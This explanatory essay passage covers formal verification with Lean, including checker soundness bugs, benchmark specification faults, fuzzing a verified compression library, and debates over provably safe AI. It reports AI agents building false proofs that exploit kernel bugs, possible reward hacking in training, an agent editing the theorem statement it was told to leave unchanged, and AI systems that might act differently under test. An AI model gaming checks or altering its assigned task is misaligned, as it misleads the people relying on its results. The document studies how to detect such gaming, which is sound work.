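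Lean's developers have moved some way towards Paulson's position without giving up their own. The kernel now checks the rules it generates for new definitions, which it used to install unchecked. Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models takes a step towards translating complicated definitions into simpler ones that a smaller checker could handle, and it catches both false proofs that OpenAI's agent built. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that the developers are also simplifying Lean's logic to make new checkers easier to write, and that the Lean Kernel Arena now compares 36 checkers. A simpler logic helps both sides of the argument because it leaves fewer rules for two programmers to misread.

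Breitner himself considers verified checkers "the real fix", and he wrote con-leche, one of the two that accepted the Riemann Hypothesis proof.

### Catching a false proof

Reviewers soon exposed Kumar's disproof. *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* reports that anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could find the cheat. The post announces a $256 bet on whether this will continue. Max, who works on formal methods and security, bets that within a year an AI-written proof of a significant result will pass comparator and have at least two experienced Lean programmers look at it, yet take at least 48 hours to expose. Thomas bets against him, although he also expects more soundness bugs and AI systems to exploit them.

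Thomas's reasoning is that a trick designed to fool the kernel tends to look odd from every other angle. He describes several ways to look:

- Write each definition back out as ordinary Lean source and compile it. The bad definition in the Collatz file fails immediately, and a program can run this test on every definition in a library.
- Open the suspicious definition in Lean's interactive display. The one from the Collatz file caused an error there too.
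- Search the source for commands that change how Lean reads a file or that send definitions directly to the kernel. There are few ways to do this, and most are easy to recognise.
- Load the exported proof into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it there, without running any of the author's code.

Gopinathan's reduction suggests another test. A real disproof of the Collatz conjecture would have to depend on facts about halving and tripling, so if someone can remove all those facts and still derive a contradiction, the argument does not disprove the conjecture.

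Thomas admits that his argument is weakest for very large libraries. People can audit a short file by hand, but a small trick hidden in 100 million lines is much harder to catch. For a library that size, they have to rely on automated tests and several checkers.

Keeping every checker up to date is the simplest precaution, since nanoda accepted the Collatz file only in an old version. It also helps to save the exported proof and record which versions accepted it. If someone finds a bug in one of those versions, the owner can run the repaired checker on the same proof.

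People who score AI provers need to be even stricter. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let a proof-search command, "apply?", report success without producing a theorem that had passed the kernel's normal check, and without the usual warning about an unfinished proof. A benchmark that counted reported successes would have credited the model with theorems it hadn't proved. The paper recommends patched versions of Lean, a fixed list of permitted commands, a check of the axioms and a record of the exact proof. The paper also recommends the strictest available checks wherever Lean's result is used as a training reward.

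People disagree about whether models already exploit bugs in proof checkers without being asked. Breitner wrote in December that he had not seen an AI agent try this in Lean unless someone had asked it to. Max thinks it may have happened, because it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the bugs it reported by looking for them or came across some when a model cheated in training.

Many AI-written proofs have not gone through these tests. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), around 45% of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, or about 325, came with Lean code. In many of these cases, nobody had systematically tested the code by 12 November.

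## When the proved statement is not the one that was needed

Even a perfect proof checker can confirm only that a proof establishes a particular statement, so people still have to decide whether that statement is the one they needed.

The wallet with a budget of 100 could go wrong in three ways even if its proofs are valid. There would be a specification gap if its designer set the limit for each payment (p ≤ 100) instead of for the total (s + p ≤ 100), which would let the wallet pay both 60 and 50. There would be a coverage gap if the obligation was right but an unproved program that reads payment requests turned "500" into 50. There would be a model gap if the bank added a fee to each payment that the wallet's records left out. People find specification gaps by comparing the formal statement with what they want, coverage gaps by testing the complete system, and model gaps by checking the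 proof's assumptions against the world.

### The compression library that crashed

lean-zip is the Lean version of the compression library zlib that de Moura cited as a success for AI. Ten AI agents wrote the code and proved theorems about it. In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported what happened when another AI agent, Claude, attacked it.

One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original data. Taken alone, this theorem is quite weak, because two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. It also doesn't cover a compressed file that an attacker has written by hand. lean-zip has other proofs about the compression format and checksums, so its users don't depend on this theorem alone.

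The experiment began with a copy of the code that had no theorems or documentation, so that Claude wouldn't learn the code was verified and give up on finding bugs. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed altered inputs to other software and check for crashes. They ran the code 105,823,818 times over about 19 hours.

The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but a 156-byte ZIP file could crash it. The header of a ZIP file gives the size of the compressed data, and in this file it was set to several exabytes, or billions of gigabytes. lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the number against the file's actual size. The ordinary unzip program does this check.

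No theorem covered the part of lean-zip that reads archives. Even a theorem that it extracts the right files might not have prevented the crash, which came from a request for memory. A useful specification would have to limit that request, for example to the size of the file, so someone would have to think of memory use in advance.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime requested n + 24 bytes. It kept this sum in 64 bits, so any result of 2⁶⁴ or more started again from 0. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum was 2⁶⁴ + 23, so the runtime set aside only 23 bytes. The program could then copy in far more data and overwrite other memory. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had the fault.

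More theorems about lean-zip would not have removed this fault, because Lean's logic describes arrays but not how the runtime allocates memory for them. The remedy is to test the compiled program, as Claude did, or to verify the runtime too, as in the 2015 proof about Milawa.

The clean result for lean-zip's own code is encouraging, but it isn't all due to the theorems. The fuzzers mostly looked for memory errors, and the Lean language prevents most of these even in code without proofs. No theorems covered the archive reader, and it had no memory error of its own either.

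### A benchmark with 80 faulty specifications

CLEVER, a 2025 benchmark, contains 161 short programming tasks, each with an English description and a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. A model must write its own specification and prove it equivalent to the reference. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave every CLEVER task to three AI agents. One agent used Claude Opus 4.6, another used GPT-5.4, and the third used Kimi K2.5. An agent that couldn't prove two specifications equivalent could report, with an argument or a counterexample, that both were reasonable readings of the English or that one was wrong. Sosso and colleagues merged the verdicts from the Claude agent's runs, inspected them by hand and sent them to CLEVER's creators, who accepted every finding.

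The audit found faults in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, or just under half. One more task had a faulty helper function. The other two agents, whose verdicts Sosso and colleagues had not used, blamed the reference in 77 of these 81 tasks at least once. The audit sorts the faults into 12 kinds, including these:

| Fault | Specifications affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning | 21 | The task asks for the largest prime, but the specification picks the smallest |
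| A condition on the input written as a requirement | 15 | No program can meet the specification when the input p is 0 |
| Missing parentheses | 12 | A program that should remove vowels can return an empty text |
| Missing constraint | 8 | A program can drop repeated items from a list |
| Missing special case | 4 | Any answer is acceptable for an empty text |
| Whole-number arithmetic that loses information | 4 | 3 − 5 counts as 0 instead of −2 |

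In 48 of the 80 specifications, the fault was a slip in writing Lean. For example, a calculation modulo p makes sense only if p is positive, so the specification should be "if p > 0, then the answer is right". If the author writes "p > 0 and the answer is right", the specification is false at p = 0 whatever the program returns, so no program can meet it.

Missing parentheses can make a specification too weak. Lean parses "A and B → C" as "(A and B) → C". If the author meant "A and (B → C)", a program can satisfy the formula by making A false.

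Impossible specifications tend to be noticed because every attempt at a proof fails, but a specification that is too weak makes the proof easier. The Claude agent proved programs correct for 34 of the 81 faulty tasks, including 13 of the 17 whose fault had weakened the specification and 21 of the other 64. A successful proof is therefore poor evidence that the specification was right.

CLEVER may have a higher error rate than most collections. In an earlier check, Sosso and colleagues found errors in only 6 of the 189 tasks in Verina, the benchmark that also scores models on code, specifications and proofs. However, the provers in that check weren't given the English descriptions, so the check could easily have missed a specification that was consistent but wrong.

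The faults also made AI provers look weaker than they were. In CLEVER's original evaluation, the best systems completed 1 of 161 tasks from start to finish. In the audit, the GPT-5.4 agent wrote and proved programs for 72 of the 78 tasks without faults. Better models and a longer time limit also contributed to the difference.

Sometimes the prover changes the statement it was asked to prove. In early runs, the Kimi agent often edited parts of the file it was supposed to leave alone, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem, so Sosso and colleagues had a program restore the original text. Comparator and the Airlock take the same precaution by setting the statement themselves.

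### How to check a specification

No program can compare a formula with an intention, but several methods expose mistakes:

- **Write a second specification independently and try to prove the two equivalent.** This exposed most of CLEVER's faults. It misses any mistake that both authors make, and a failed proof may only mean that the English was ambiguous, as in 13 of CLEVER's tasks.
- **Prove that at least one program meets the specification.** This rules out impossible specifications. It also closes a loophole in CLEVER's test, which counts two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs meet both. If no program meets either one, they pass.
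- **Test the specification on wrong answers as well as right ones.** An empty text or an unchanged input is a good wrong answer to start with. Sosso and colleagues report that another group's random tests of CLEVER's specifications flagged 18 tasks, 16 of them because the specification demanded too little.
- **Ask a model to find a counterexample.** People can check a specific counterexample without trusting the model that found it.

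*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) expects AI to make proofs so easy to produce that the main difficulty becomes defining the specification. It adds that writing a specification is far easier than writing a proof, and that AI could help translate between English and formal language. The audit gives this view some support, since the best agent produced a reasonable specification for 98.8% of the tasks over its runs. But this figure rests mainly on the agents' own verdicts, and each task was a single short function.

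Larger software is harder to specify. Metz reports in *The New York Times* that start-ups and AI companies hope to verify the world's software with Lean. He also reports that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application. None of the four methods will reliably reveal a requirement that nobody has thought of, such as a ban on the timing leaks in Chlipala's examples.

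### Checking an AI agent's reasoning about code

Translation also matters when the answer being checked is in English. For example, a programmer might ask an AI agent whether two versions of a function always return the same result. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, extract formal claims from the agent's answer and use verification and program analysis tools to check its reasoning.

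The 2025 version of *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* tests a formal check of an agent's reasoning on 20 questions about whether two programs were equivalent. The agent got 8 wrong, and the check caught 6 of these. The paper also covers 20 cases where a program might use a variable before giving it a value, and the check validated the agent's reasoning in 13.

The method is useful as a filter, but the evidence includes only eight wrong answers, so the true share it catches could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 97%. The formal check examines the extracted claims, so it can miss a mistake if the extraction leaves out or alters the faulty step. An answer that the method fails to validate isn't necessarily wrong.

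### Proving a whole AI system safe

The most ambitious proposals would prove that an entire AI system is safe in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or some other quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

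They argue that tests alone can't give enough confidence in a powerful system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. They draw a comparison with bridges, of which about a quarter built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. A better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

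Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a similar case in 2023 in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a neural network that had learned to add. An automated method extracted a Python program from it, and the researchers proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example. It also involves no world model, because arithmetic fully defines the right answer. The proof covers the Python program rather than the network.

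Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should overestimate what could happen. The tool models in Proof-Carrying Contracts do this on a small scale when they allow for failures and price changes.

A model has to include what really happens but be narrow enough for a proof to be possible. Suppose the dam from the section on successors can release 800 cubic metres of water a second with its gates open, and the largest inflow on record is 600. If the model allows for inflows up to 700, a program that opens the gates in time can have a proof that the water stays below the top. An inflow of 900 would still send water over the top. If the model allows for 900, no such proof exists, because water could arrive faster than the gates can release it.

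Probabilities don't remove this problem. Suppose the verifier proves that the yearly chance of a flood is at most one in a million if the model is right, and engineers are 99% sure that it is right. All they can conclude is that the chance is at most

0.000001 + 0.01 ≈ 1%.

A proof of one in a billion would leave this figure at about 1%.

### The dispute over world models

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that adequate world models are out of reach for the most important AI threats. Formal verification for the Perseverance rover's Mars landing covered only software. By the estimates he cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Removing every software fault would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

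His main example is a machine that makes DNA. He says that proving a new sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data about the body's starting state, and researchers at Google produced 1.4 petabytes of data by mapping about a millionth of a human brain.

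Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used testing tool, makes a more general objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that proving safety relative to a world model doesn't solve the problem, and that "you've just moved it around a bit", because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time examining specific threats. He also thinks that even a language model with only a few billion parameters is far too large for current verification tools.

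Proponents reply that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than they make. Martinez Suñe points out that the specification can allow a small probability of harm, so the approach doesn't require a zero failure rate. Another reader objects that the DNA proposal was narrower than Dickson suggests, and that proving a machine never makes a sequence on a list of known pathogens doesn't require simulating a body. This objection is fair, and the narrower proposal is much more practical. But the machine could still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list, so the guarantee is limited by what biologists know.

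The narrower reply doesn't work for every threat. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which answers both Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds, aims to cover AI systems that might be too good at exploiting human psychology for people to talk to directly. One commenter asks how anyone could build a model that safely overestimates what might happen in a human mind. I don't know of a good answer. A model that allowed for any human reaction would include the harmful ones, so no proof could exclude them.

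Another commenter calls useful overestimates "risible" and adds that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The second point seems wrong to me. The dam's guarantee holds only for inflows up to 700, so operators can use an upstream gauge to see when the guarantee no longer applies. Monitoring lets people detect a model gap, though the warning may come too late.

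### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop this approach, with £59 million. Dalrymple initially directed the programme. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

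The plan has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning because AI companies' general models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later announced on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it would not run a planned second round of projects on physical systems and would focus applications on cybersecurity.

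Nora Ammann, who took over as director, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She moves the £18 million to open-source tools for modelling and verification, and accepts that early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. The programme therefore funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and edge cases, and monitoring that compares new observations with the world model.

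By December, ARIA was accepting proposals on a rolling basis from teams that would build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, state their assumptions clearly and have a separate partner attack each system. Those attacks are a good way to find gaps in what the proofs cover, like the ones in lean-zip. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

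ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to the critics. Still, the change moves the work to a field where the world model is much less of a problem, because software mostly interacts with other software. Ammann notes that in an earlier American programme, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks, including on a manned helicopter. Success in cybersecurity would be strong evidence that AI can make verification cheaper, but weak evidence that anyone can model a society or a human body well enough for a proof. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to physical systems such as power grids and medical devices.

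### Why a stronger theory does not close these gaps

Löb's theorem does not affect the wallet, the Airlock or the 1996 packet filters, but they still depend on a specification that states the right requirement, on the unproved parts around the checker, and on facts about the world.

People can often prove a theory sound in a stronger one, but no mathematical theory, however strong, can establish how large the river's inflow will ever get. Someone could add the axiom that the inflow never exceeds 700 and then complete the proof about the dam, but the axiom would not change how much water the river brings.

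Gödel's completeness theorem doesn't help either. Despite its name, it guarantees a proof only for statements that hold in every situation that satisfies the axioms. If the axioms allow an inflow of 900, they don't imply that the dam is safe, even if no such flood ever comes.

An agent that overcame the Löbian obstacle would still have this problem. Suppose the dam program could prove that its successor, and every later successor, would keep the water below the top. Each version would inherit the assumption that the inflow never exceeds 700, so the water could still go over the top in a larger flood even if all the proofs were valid.
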